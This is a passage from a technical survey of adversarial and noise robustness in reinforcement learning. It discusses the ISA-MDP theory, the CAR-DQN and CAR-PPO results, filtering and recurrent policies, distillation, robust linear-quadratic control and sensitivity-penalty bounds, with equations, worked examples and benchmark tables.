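The group that measured the attacks on Hopper and Ant argues that the conflict almost disappears in practice. Its papers *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) start from the observation that an attack on a video game rarely changes what the player should do. For example, an attacked frame of Pong still shows the ball moving in the same direction, even if the network now picks the wrong action.

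They express this with the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state:

$$B^{*}(s)=\big\{y\in B(s)\,:\,\arg\max_a Q^{*}(y,a)=\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s,a)\big\}$$

Here Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy on clean observations. B*(s) contains only the observations in B(s) that have the same best action, or the same set of tied best actions, as the true state s. The adversary in an ISA-MDP can only choose observations from B*(s).

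In an ISA-MDP, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. It takes the best action for the reading it receives, and every permitted reading has the same best actions as the true state, so its actions are always optimal. It therefore achieves J* against any permitted adversary, and no policy can exceed J*. This holds from every starting state, so an ISA-MDP always has a policy that is best from every state, unlike SA-MDPs in general.

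Li and colleagues also give an operator for computing values under attack:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{y\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{b}Q(y,b)\big)\Big]$$

The operator models an agent that picks the action that looks best from the observation, although the action's value depends on the true state. In an ISA-MDP, Q* is a fixed point of this operator. Unlike the Bellman operators for robust MDPs, it is not a contraction, so applying it repeatedly may not lead to Q*. For environments with smooth rewards and dynamics, Li and colleagues prove that the error left after repeated application is at most proportional to the size of the perturbation.

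The theorem is correct, but its assumptions exclude the difficult cases. In the two-state example, A and B have different best actions, so B*(A) contains only A and B*(B) contains only B. The adversary therefore can't change the observation, and the matching action is optimal with no gap between nominal and robust return. The result doesn't help if a real sensor can confuse A with B. Its practical value depends on how often B(s) contains readings outside B*(s).

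### How rare are the excluded states?

Let the perturbation set B(s) contain every reading within a distance ε of s. Li and colleagues prove that the exceptions, where some reading in B(s) has a different best action from s, all lie within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or a state where Q* jumps and the best action changes. When Q* is continuous, the values of steering left and steering right must be equal somewhere between a state where left is better and one where right is better.

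They then argue that such states are rare, assuming that the set of ties is nearly empty in complex tasks and that the set of jumps has zero volume. From this they estimate the volume of these states at about ε^d, where d is the number of state dimensions. With ε = 0.01 and ten dimensions, this gives 10⁻²⁰.

That estimate doesn't hold for most control problems. The proof requires Q* to be continuous and only finitely many states to have ties between optimal actions. In a connected state space of two or more dimensions, finitely many points can't separate one region from another, so these conditions make a single action optimal everywhere, and the controller needs no sensor.

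In a task that needs different actions in different regions, the ties usually form a surface between those regions. The exceptional states then form a layer around the surface, with a volume proportional to ε. Suppose the state is a point in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the best action changes halfway along one side. With ε = 0.01, about 2% of the states are exceptional, whereas a volume of ε¹⁰ would be only one part in 10²⁰.

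The 2024 paper made a stronger assumption, that B(s) equals B*(s) for every state. On a connected state space, this fails for any task that needs more than one action, because a chain of steps shorter than ε links any two states, and the assumption would give every state in the chain the same best action. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by restricting the adversary, although Li and colleagues still describe the difference from an ordinary SA-MDP as negligible in complex environments.

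The volume these states occupy is also a poor guide to how often a controller visits them. A vehicle that can only steer left or right switches between the two at the centre of the lane. A good controller keeps the vehicle close to the centre, so the vehicle may spend most of its time where a small sensor error changes which action appears best.

The assumption is much easier to defend for Atari games. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, a single grey level, whereas moving the ball by one pixel changes the brightness of some pixels by far more. The attack therefore can't turn one real game state into another, such as a ball going up into a ball going down. Li and colleagues show examples from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the direction of the ball or the cars is still clear after an attack. By contrast, a position sensor with an error of 10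 centimetres can report a position that the vehicle could really have.

### Continuous actions

The proof uses the theory's assumption that there are finitely many actions. If one action is strictly best in a state and Q* is continuous, every other action stays worse within some distance of that state. Because there are finitely many actions, the smallest of these distances is positive, so the same action is best throughout a small neighbourhood of the state. This can fail with infinitely many actions, because the distances can shrink to zero.

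In continuous control, each state normally has its own best action. If a vehicle can steer at any angle, for example, the best angle changes slightly with every centimetre of offset from the centre line. B*(s) then contains only the true state, so the adversary can't alter the observation. The theorem still holds, but it no longer covers any sensor error.

The nominal optimum can also be the worst-case optimum in a task where the ISA-MDP excludes every disturbance. In one such task, a controller must choose a number a equal to its position s and loses (a − s)². The position is uniformly distributed along a long track, and each reading may be wrong by up to ε. The nominally optimal policy sets a equal to its reading, so its worst-case loss is ε². No policy has a lower worst-case loss averaged over positions, because two positions 2ε apart can produce the same reading, and any choice of a for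 that reading misses at least one of them by ε or more. The ISA condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a shared optimum.

With random noise, the best nominal policy and the most robust policy can differ again. Suppose the position follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor adds independent normal noise with variance 0.25. The best response to a single reading y is 0.8y, because extreme readings are more likely to contain a large error. This policy has an expected loss of 0.20 under noise, compared with 0.25 for a policy that plays y. On clean readings, its expected loss is 0.04 and the other policy's is 0, so the robust policy has to give up a little nominal return.

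Li and colleagues test their method on continuous control with four simulated robots. Their attacks use ordinary perturbation sets of fixed size instead of B*(s). The experiments show how well the training method works in practice, but they don't extend the theorem to continuous actions.

### When the nominal policy is already nearly robust

If the two objectives disagree only slightly, the nominal loss may be too small to matter. Suppose that Q* changes by at most K for each unit of distance between states, whatever the action. When the true state is s and the reading y is at most ε away, the nominally optimal policy takes the action that is best for y. Comparing the Q-values at s with those at y costs at most Kε in each direction, so this action is at most 2Kε worse than the best action for s. Adding up the discounted mistakes gives

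$$G(\pi^{*})\le\frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The inequality at the start of this section implies that the nominal loss of a worst-case optimal policy has the same limit, including for continuous actions. This also explains why the exceptional states near a tie may do little harm. The adversary can change the action there, but the two actions are almost equally good.

The bound is often weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and K may grow in proportion to that factor. The bound also doesn't help where a small error can be disastrous, such as at the edge of a cliff, because K is then very large or Q* is discontinuous.

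Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for uncertain transitions. They measure a policy by its long-run average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. For each state and action, the true transition probabilities may differ from the nominal ones by at most σ in total variation, so at most a fraction σ of the probability moves to other next states. They also assume that under every policy and every permitted set of transition probabilities, the system ends up in a single group of recurring states.

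Their bound uses a quantity H₀, the nominal bias span. It measures how much more total reward an optimal agent collects from the best starting state than from the worst before its average settles down, and they set it to 1 if it would be smaller. If ρ* is the best nominal average reward, ρ*_σ the best worst-case average reward and ρ^π_σ the worst-case average reward of a policy π, then some nominally optimal policy π satisfies

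$$\rho^{*}-\sigma H_0\;\le\;\rho^{\pi}_{\sigma}\;\le\;\rho^{*}_{\sigma}\;\le\;\rho^{*}$$

Moving a fraction σ of the probability can reduce the expected future advantage by at most σH₀ per step. With σ = 0.01 and H₀ = 5, the nominally optimal policy is within 0.05 reward per step of the best robust policy. The best robust policy also loses at most 0.05 per step under the nominal transition probabilities, because they belong to the uncertainty set.

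Yang and colleagues use σH₀ to separate two regimes. If an engineer can tolerate an error larger than roughly σH₀, solving the nominal problem is enough. If the engineer needs finer accuracy, solving the nominal problem is no longer guaranteed to be enough, and learning a robust policy can take more samples. The bound holds for at least one nominally optimal policy but not necessarily for all of them, so when several policies tie on the nominal task, others may be much less robust.

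This result doesn't carry over directly to noisy observations, because σ measures a change in the transition probabilities, not the size of a sensor error. If a tiny error makes a policy switch actions, the distribution of the next state can change completely. The effective σ would then be close to 1, even if the sensor is very accurate.

### Why standard training still produces fragile policies

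Li and colleagues explain why standard training can fail to produce robust controllers even if the ordinary optimal policy, which it aims at, is robust. They argue that training only approximates Q*, the optimal action-value function, and minimizes the average error. A small average error can still include large errors in a few states, which an adversary can seek out.

A Q-function that is wrong in very few places can leave a policy vulnerable to an adversary in every state. Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1, and an adversary can shift the reading by up to 0.01. A learned Q-function is correct except in 50 intervals, spaced 0.02 apart and each one millionth wide. In those intervals its values are wrong by 1, enough to change the chosen action. The average error is only 0.00005, and the policy almost never makes a mistake on clean observations. But every position is within 0.01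 of a faulty interval, so the adversary can cause a mistake anywhere. Random noise would almost never move the reading into one of these intervals.

Li and colleagues prove that in some MDPs, for any average-type error measure and any tolerance, there is a Q-function within that tolerance of Q* that an adversary can exploit in essentially every state. If the largest error is small instead, the adversary in the same MDP can succeed only in a set of states of size about 2ε, near the point where the best action changes. In those states an adversary can exploit even Q*. The 2025 paper extends the argument to methods that train the policy directly, using the divergence between action distributions in place of the error in Q.

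Nobody can measure the distance to Q* during training, because Q* is unknown. Algorithms reduce the Bellman error instead, which is the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation for optimal values. If 𝒯* is the operator on the right-hand side of that equation, its contraction property gives

$$\max_{s,a}|Q-Q^{*}|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}|\mathcal{T}^{*}Q-Q|$$

If the maximum Bellman error is small, the maximum distance from Q* must also be small. Li and colleagues give a counterexample showing that a small average Bellman error does not guarantee this.

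These theorems show that a Q-function can be fragile even when its average error is small. Li and colleagues leave to future work whether ordinary training tends to produce such Q-functions.

### CAR-DQN

The largest error over all states is impossible to compute in a large task, so Li and colleagues use an approximation. They apply it to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the Q-function, and call the result CAR-DQN, for "consistent adversarial robust". For a batch of recorded transitions from s_i to s′_i, the training loss is

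$$\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{y\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s'_i,a')-Q(y,a_i)\Big|$$

Here Q̄ is an older copy of the network that supplies stable targets. Unlike the ordinary training loss, this loss uses the reading y near s_i with the largest error, and it gives transitions with larger errors more weight α_i. When the parameter λ is 0, only the worst transition in the batch counts, and as λ grows the weights become equal.

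The next table compares a standard network with CAR-DQN when an attacker can change each pixel by 1/255. The attacker searches with projected gradient descent, which refines the perturbation over ten steps.

| Game | Standard DQN, clean | Standard DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, clean | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
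| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,350 | 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 |

With CAR-DQN, the robustness gap nearly vanishes and nominal return falls only in Freeway, by 2%, as we would expect if the same policy were optimal for both nominal and robust return. Where nominal return rose, some of the gain may come from longer training, because Li and colleagues started from a standard network trained for 6 million steps and trained CAR-DQN for another 4.5 million. The small gap also depends on the size of the attack. When they tripled the permitted change to 3/255 without retraining, the RoadRunner score under attack fell to 28,588.

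The CAR-DQN experiments also included networks trained on the average Bellman error and on the average squared error, to test whether training on the largest error matters. Under attack, these networks fell to or near the lowest possible scores in Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway, the network trained on squared error scored about 22 with or without an attack, compared with 33 for CAR-DQN, so its stability came with a large loss of nominal return.

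A second comparison suggests that most of the protection comes from the search over nearby readings. When CAR-DQN kept that search but weighted all transitions equally, it still scored 1,316 under attack in BankHeist and 36,760 in RoadRunner. When it put all the weight on the worst transition, it scored only 24,540 in RoadRunner. The search penalises the network whenever a nearby reading has a value far from the target for the true state, which also makes the Q-function flatter. The experiments therefore support training on nearby readings more clearly than they support the theory about the largest error.

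### CAR-PPO

For the simulated robots, Li and colleagues modified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Their version, CAR-PPO, evaluates each recorded action at the most damaging nearby reading and again gives the worst samples more weight. The table also includes SA-PPO, which is PPO with the sensitivity penalty of Zhang and colleagues. Each worst-case figure is the lowest return across six attacks.

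| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, worst | SA-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, worst | CAR-PPO, clean | CAR-PPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 3,518 | 1,286 | 3,711 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 | 336 | 4,875 | 997 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 4,780 | 1,443 | 5,053 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,367 | 2,355 | 5,029 | 3,099 |

CAR-PPO has the best worst-case return on all four robots. Its nominal return is higher than PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, about the same on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. A controller can therefore become much more robust with little or no measured loss of nominal return, at least relative to PPO.

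The results don't show that the ISA-MDP describes these tasks. In an ISA-MDP, the optimal policy has no robustness gap, but CAR-PPO still loses 55% of its return on Hopper and 38% on Ant under the strongest attack. Either these policies are far from optimal or the attacks change which action is best. The second is to be expected when actions are continuous.

The outcome also depends heavily on tuning. On Walker2d, with the same search method as in the table, λ = 100 gave a clean return of 4,755 and a worst-case return of 4,303. These fell to 3,247 and 1,098 with λ = 10, and to 3,400 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. In their later study of policy-gradient training, Li and colleagues still hold that the two objectives agree in most practical tasks, but they report that direct training against the strongest adversary usually produces policies with much lower nominal returns. Training may therefore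 not find a policy that is optimal for both objectives, even where one exists.

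## How much can filtering past observations recover?

Most of the policies compared so far, including CAR-PPO, act only on the latest observation. They lose nothing by doing so when the sensor is exact, but when it is noisy, earlier readings provide extra evidence about the true state. If a vehicle's sensor has placed it left of the centre line for a full second and then places it on the right once, the vehicle is probably still on the left, but a policy without memory has to steer by the last reading.

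### Belief states

A filter combines past readings and actions into an estimate of the current state. In its general form the estimate is a belief state, which Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, define as a probability distribution over the true states given the history. If the old belief is b, the agent takes action a and the sensor then reads y, the new belief is

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;T(y\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

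The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to predict the next state s′. Multiplying by the noise kernel T(y | s′) then gives more weight to states that are more likely to produce the reading y, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a variant of the vehicle example, the sensor still reports the wrong side 20% of the time, but gusts last, so the vehicle stays on the same side from one step to the next with probability 0.9, whatever the controller does. After one "left" reading, the belief in "left" is 80%, and a second "left" raises it to 92%. If the third reading is "right", the belief in "left" is still 56%, so the best action is still the one for "left". Memory would not help in the original example, where each gust was independent of the one before.

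### A Kalman filter for a random walk

When the dynamics are linear and all noise is Gaussian, the belief is always a normal distribution, so the filter only has to track a mean and a variance. This is the Kalman filter. Suppose a position changes at each step by a random amount with variance 1, and the sensor adds an independent error, also with variance 1. The controller has to name the position, and its cost is the squared error. The filter moves its last estimate part of the way towards each new reading:

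$$\hat x_t=\hat x_{t-1}+K\,(y_t-\hat x_{t-1})$$

The gain K depends on how uncertain the estimate is compared with the sensor. If the old estimate had error variance V, the random step raises the variance to V + 1. The sensor's noise variance is 1, so the best gain is K = (V + 1)/(V + 2). The correction then reduces the error variance to (1 − K)(V + 1), which also equals (V + 1)/(V + 2). With repeated updates, V converges to the value that satisfies V = (V + 1)/(V + 2). This simplifies to V² + V = 1, so V and K are both about 0.618.

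The best a policy without memory can do here is use the reading as its estimate, which gives an error variance of 1. The filter therefore removes 38% of the performance loss caused by the noise.

If the sensor becomes perfect but the filter keeps its gain, the estimate still moves only 61.8% of the way to each reading, so it lags behind the true position. The error after each step is 0.382 times the sum of the old error and the new random step. The steady-state error variance therefore satisfies V = 0.382²(V + 1), which gives V = 0.171. Using the perfect readings directly would give V = 0.

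| Gain | Cost, perfect sensor | Cost, noisy sensor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trust the reading) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| 0.618 (best under noise) | 0.171 | 0.618 | 0.447 |

The lowest possible cost with a perfect sensor is 0, so the second column is also the nominal loss per step. The middle row is a good compromise. It achieves about three quarters of the possible noise reduction with about a quarter of the nominal loss, because the noisy cost changes little near its minimum.

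The filter recovers more when the position is more predictable. If the random steps have a variance of 0.01, the best gain is about 0.095 and the filter removes 90% of the loss caused by the noise. If their variance is 100, the old estimate is nearly useless and the filter removes only 1%.

The method also relies on errors averaging out, and an adversary's errors may not. If an adversary shifts every reading by +1, the filter's estimate also shifts by +1. Its squared error is then 1.171, including the error from lag, while a policy that uses the raw readings has a squared error of 1. Memory alone therefore does not protect against the worst case.

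### Inferring the noise level

The filter has a nominal loss of 0.171 because it uses one fixed gain for two noise levels. If the sensor were known to be perfect, the gain could be set to 1 and the nominal loss would be zero.

The filter can estimate the noise level from the readings themselves. The mean squared change between consecutive readings is 1 with the perfect sensor and 3 with the noisy one, and a hundred readings are usually enough to tell the two apart. If the size of the random steps is also unknown, the filter can use the correlation between consecutive changes. An error that raises one reading lowers the next change, so the noisy sensor produces a correlation of −1/3, while a random walk measured without noise produces none. A filter that adapts its gain in this way incurs most of the loss only while it is still estimating the noise level. However, the noise level has to stay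 the same for long enough, and an adversary could imitate a good sensor until an error would do the most damage.

*Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2024) builds this ability into a policy network by including a Kalman filter as one of its layers. The layer computes an internal observation and its noise variance from the history, so the filter's gain can change from step to step. The layer isn't given the physical equations, and training adjusts all of it to increase the return.

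One test of the Kalman layer requires a single policy to handle noise levels that change from episode to episode. The agent receives noisy numbers and has to decide whether their hidden mean is above or below zero. It can request another number, sometimes for a small penalty. The agent with the Kalman layer learned to request more numbers when the noise was larger, and it matched the return of an agent that received the exact statistical estimate and its uncertainty. At noise levels higher than any in training, it fell behind that agent but still did better than the other networks with memory.

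### Learned filters in control tasks

In some systems, a simple filter in front of an existing controller is enough. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tests one on a simulated fluid flow with noisy sensors. The filter predicts the next sensor values from its last estimate and the controller's action, then gives the new measurement a weight of one tenth. Without retraining, the controller reached an average cost of 74.92, compared with 71.93 for a matched policy from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.09 to 7.08, inside the 10% margin the study had set beforehand. In the random walk, a weight of one tenth would suit only a sensor with a noise variance of 90. This weight works in the flow because the filter already predicts much of what happens next.

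When no such model is available, the policy can learn to use its history. A recurrent network does this by passing an internal memory from each step to the next. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares recurrent and memoryless policies for dosing a simulated patient. Recurrence helped little when the policy saw the full state, but it clearly helped when the observations were noisy and left out the number of healthy cells. In that setting, the memoryless policies often lost their gains later in training.

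Luis and colleagues tested their Kalman layer on nine simulated control tasks with Gaussian noise on the observations. Its return was the best, or comparable to the best, on five of them. Other kinds of memory were less dependable, and on some tasks a standard recurrent network and a transformer barely improved on a policy with no memory.

They also give figures for two balancing tasks from another benchmark, with the agent that sees the true state as an upper limit:

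| Policy | Noisy cart-pole | Noisy pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.225 | 0.406 |
| Linear memory without the filter's correction step | 0.528 | 0.639 |
| Kalman layer | 0.535 | 0.677 |
| Standard recurrent network (GRU) | 0.486 | 0.701 |
| True state | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The Kalman layer recovers 40% of the performance gap between a policy with no memory and one that sees the true state in the first task, and 50% in the second. Most of this gain comes from having any memory, since the same network without the correction step does nearly as well. No filter could recover the whole gap, because noisy readings never reveal the state exactly.

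When Luis and colleagues removed the noise from six of the control tasks, agents with the Kalman layer generally matched the agents that saw the true state, so the layer does not stop a policy from learning well with a clean sensor. Because they trained separate agents for each noise level, this comparison doesn't measure how much nominal performance a policy loses when trained with noise.

### Copying a policy that sees the true state

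The true state is available in a simulator, so engineers can first train an expert policy on true states and then train a second policy, the student, to imitate the expert from histories of noisy observations. This method is called distillation. Song and colleagues compare it with applying reinforcement learning directly to the last few observations.

Their theory includes a sensor that shows the true state with probability at least 1 − p and may otherwise show anything. With S possible states, a belief computed from only the last L observations differs from the full belief, on average, by at most

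$$2\sqrt{S}\,(8p)^{L/2}$$

The difference here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2. With 100 states and p = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 for three observations and 0.036 for five. So when observations are rarely wrong, remembering only the last few is almost as good as remembering all of them.

Whether the student can use this memory to imitate the expert depends on the dynamics. If they are deterministic, each reading adds information about the state, and later transitions don't degrade it. Song and colleagues prove that the return lost by distillation is then at most of order p, plus a term that shrinks as L grows. Random dynamics keep adding uncertainty. In the extreme case where the state is drawn afresh at every step, old readings carry no information about the current state, so the student keeps making mistakes however long its memory is.

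Copying can also miss the best action. In the earlier example with two states and a safe action, the safe action was best when the readings were wrong 40% of the time. An expert that sees the true state never takes it, so the student has no example to copy. Reinforcement learning on the noisy readings can discover the safe action.

Song and colleagues found results consistent with this in three simulated walking and running tasks where the policy had to work from a few recent observations. With deterministic dynamics, the best form of distillation, in which the expert corrects the student in situations the student has reached, gave the highest returns in all three tasks and took less computing time. As they added more noise to the motors, reinforcement learning's advantage over distillation generally grew.

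Song and colleagues also improved the student by changing the expert. In a task with motor noise of standard deviation 0.2, some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid and modest for a dog-like robot. The actions of the experts trained with more noise were easier to predict from the student's observations. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to these experts acting similarly in similar states, so that confusing two such states does the student less harm. The benefit disappeared when the dynamics were deterministic.

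### Linear systems with an adversary

For linear systems, control theory can say how much performance a controller gives up when it prepares for an adversary as well as for random noise. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, consider a system whose state x responds to the controller's input u:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t$$

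The matrices A and B describe the dynamics, w is random noise with variance σ_w² in every direction, and δ is a disturbance chosen by an adversary. The cost per step, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, penalises distance from the target and control effort. The nominal cost NC is the long-run average cost without the adversary. The adversarially robust problem is to minimise the average cost when the adversary, which sees the state and the noise so far, chooses δ to maximise that cost within a limit on the average squared size of δ.

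To solve it, Lee and colleagues first replace the limit with a price. The adversary pays γ² times the squared size of each push, where γ is unrelated to the discount factor. A high price keeps the adversary weak, and the solution approaches the ordinary optimal controller F⋆. A lower price gives a more cautious controller F_γ. Leaving aside factors that matter less here, their upper bound on the nominal cost of this caution is

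$$\mathrm{NC}(F_\gamma)-\mathrm{NC}(F_\star)\;\le\;c\,\sigma_w^2\left(\frac{\gamma_\infty^2}{\gamma^2-\gamma_\infty^2}\right)^{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}\right)^{2}$$

Here γ_∞ is the smallest γ for which some controller can keep the adversary's damage finite, and the bound requires γ to be sufficiently far above it. The factor c depends on the system's other properties, such as the number of inputs, the sizes of A and B, and how strongly the controlled system amplifies noise.

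The remaining symbol, ν, measures controllability. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian,

$$W=\sum_{t=0}^{\ell}A^tBB^{\top}(A^{\top})^t$$

which describes how far inputs over ℓ + 1 steps can move the state in each direction. If ν is small, there is some direction in which the controller can hardly move the system.

For large γ and small ν, the bound is proportional to σ_w²/(γ⁴ν). The adversary's best push is proportional to 1/γ², so the cautious controller differs from the ordinary one by about that much. Because the ordinary controller is optimal, a small departure from it raises the cost in proportion to the square of the departure, which gives the fourth power. A lower bound with the same dependence on γ shows that the loss is not a product of loose estimates.

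When a system is poorly controllable, a small disturbance does lasting damage, and the controller has to change its behaviour a lot to prepare for it. In a system with one state variable, where A = Q = R = σ_w² = 1, γ² = 10 and B = 1, preparing for the adversary raises the nominal cost by 0.4%, from 1.618 to 1.625. If B = 0.5, so that the same control input moves the system half as far, the nominal cost rises by 6.6%, from 2.562 to 2.731.

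### Noisy sensors and poor observability

In that version of the problem, the controller sees the exact state, so the extra cost is a nominal loss as this report uses the term. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to noisy sensors. Its "nominal" cost includes the sensor noise and leaves out only the adversary, so the corresponding loss is in noisy return.

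Filtering depends on observability, which is how clearly the readings reveal each part of the state. The observability Gramian has the same form as W, with Aᵀ and the transposed sensor matrix in place of A and B. Lee and colleagues prove that a small singular value of this Gramian worsens the bound on the filter's extra error, just as ν does for control. Their result assumes that the adversary pushes the state and that the sensor noise is purely random. A robust filter in this setting is designed for larger movements of the state, so in the one-dimensional case it gives more weight to the latest reading and lets in more sensor noise.

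For one state variable and one sensor, they also let the adversary disturb the readings. They computed the extra error exactly for a system with A = 0.9 and compared it with their bounds. The extra error grew as the sensor's response to the state weakened. The lower bound followed it closely, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying which systems lose accuracy than for predicting how much they lose.

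Weak control and weak sensing also compound each other's effect on the trade-off. Lee and colleagues simulated an object with a position and a velocity, where one parameter set both how well the input could move the position and how much the position readings revealed about the velocity. Lowering the parameter widened the trade-off for control when the state was known exactly and for estimation alone, and the two effects compounded when the controller had to rely on noisy readings. In a second example, a camera watched one point on a pole balanced on a cart. Watching a lower point revealed less about the pole's angle and made the trade-off more severe.

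Caution can also improve performance instead of reducing it when the model is wrong. Lee and colleagues designed controllers for the pole using simplified, linear equations, then tested them on the true, nonlinear ones with only slight random noise. At all three camera points, the robust controller performed clearly better than the ordinary one, which was optimal only for the linear equations.

### Optimal filters can make fragile controllers

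The standard solution for a linear system with noisy sensors is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, then treats the estimate as exact and applies the controller that would be best for a known state. No controller performs better on average, but John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG can be extremely sensitive to errors in the model.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) uses a version of Doyle's example. The LQG controller keeps the system stable only if the real effect of its inputs is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled effect, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. A controller that sees the exact state has guaranteed stability margins, so the fragility comes from having to estimate the state.

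Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem, because it aims at the same optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, computing returns exactly instead of simulating them. The best policy's cost was 8.3% higher than the LQG controller's, and the policy was almost as fragile, with a stable range of 0.9633 to 1.0109.

They then multiplied the policy's inputs by a random factor during training, up to 40% above or below 1. Larger variations gave wider margins but higher costs. Adding more random disturbance to the state would have narrowed the margins in this example. A filter that handles sensor noise well can still fail under a disturbance its design left out.

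### Recurrent policies against learned adversaries

The shifted readings in the random walk suggest that memory helps against an adversary only if the policy learns what the adversary does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tests this with a method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA alternates between training the policy network and training a second network that chooses the perturbations, holding one fixed while the other trains.

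Memory can help in principle, as a small grid world shows. An adversary that can shift the displayed position by one cell repeatedly drives the ordinary optimal policy into a trap, but a controller with eight memory states earns almost the full reward against the same adversary. However, that controller solves the problem for only one fixed adversary, and a new adversary could adapt to it.

The study compared policies trained with and without a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common recurrent network, on four simulated robots. The table gives the return on clean observations and then the lowest return under six kinds of attack. Each entry is for the median agent by robustness out of 21.

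| Robot | PPO, no memory | PPO, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,060 / 784 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 5,696 / −513 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 |

When the policy was trained without an adversary, adding memory made little difference to the worst-case return and slightly lowered it on HalfCheetah. When trained with the adversary, the LSTM policy had higher clean and worst-case returns than the memoryless policy on all four robots, although the worst-case difference on HalfCheetah was small compared with the spread between episodes.

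Compared with ordinary PPO, adversarial training without memory reduced the clean return by 14% to 30%. With the LSTM, the clean return fell by 1% on Ant, 12% on Walker2d and 19% on HalfCheetah, and rose by 10% on Hopper. Much of the nominal loss in adversarial training may therefore come from requiring a policy without memory to be safe on every single reading. These results are for attacks, so they don't show how the LSTM policies perform under random noise.

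Even with memory, the Ant robot lost 87% of its return under the strongest attack. Its observations have 111 dimensions, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots, which gives an attacker many more ways to exploit irregularities in the network itself. Training the LSTM policy with a sensitivity penalty like that of Zhang and colleagues raised Ant's worst-case return from 716 to 3,765 and reduced its clean return only from 5,612 to 5,359.

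## How do penalties on the policy's sensitivity work, and what do they cost?

The recurrent policy for Ant became more robust when trained with a sensitivity penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when a small change in the observation changes the policy's actions. Many robust training methods use this kind of penalty because it requires no adversarial network and no extra simulator runs.

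### A bound on the robustness gap

The idea behind these penalties comes from Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues. An adversary that changes only observations can do harm only by changing the policy's actions. The theorem measures the change in the policy's action distribution by the total variation distance D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no actions in common.

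Suppose a false reading moves the action distribution by a distance δ. The policy then acts as it would have on the true reading with probability 1 − δ, and differently with probability δ. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, a single deviation can reduce the return by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). The risk recurs at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these together gives

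$$G(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s}\max_{y\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid y)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues' constant, 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max, is slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) on the first term in the brackets. With γ = 0.99, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. They also proved that the bound still holds with an average over the states the policy visits in place of the maximum over all states.

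The original bound is only 1% lower than the corrected one, but the actual loss can exceed it. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step until its first mistake and −1 per step afterward. If an adversary raises the chance of a mistake from 0 to 0.00001 per step, the return falls by 0.1998, which is more than the original bound of 0.1980 but within the corrected bound of 0.2000.

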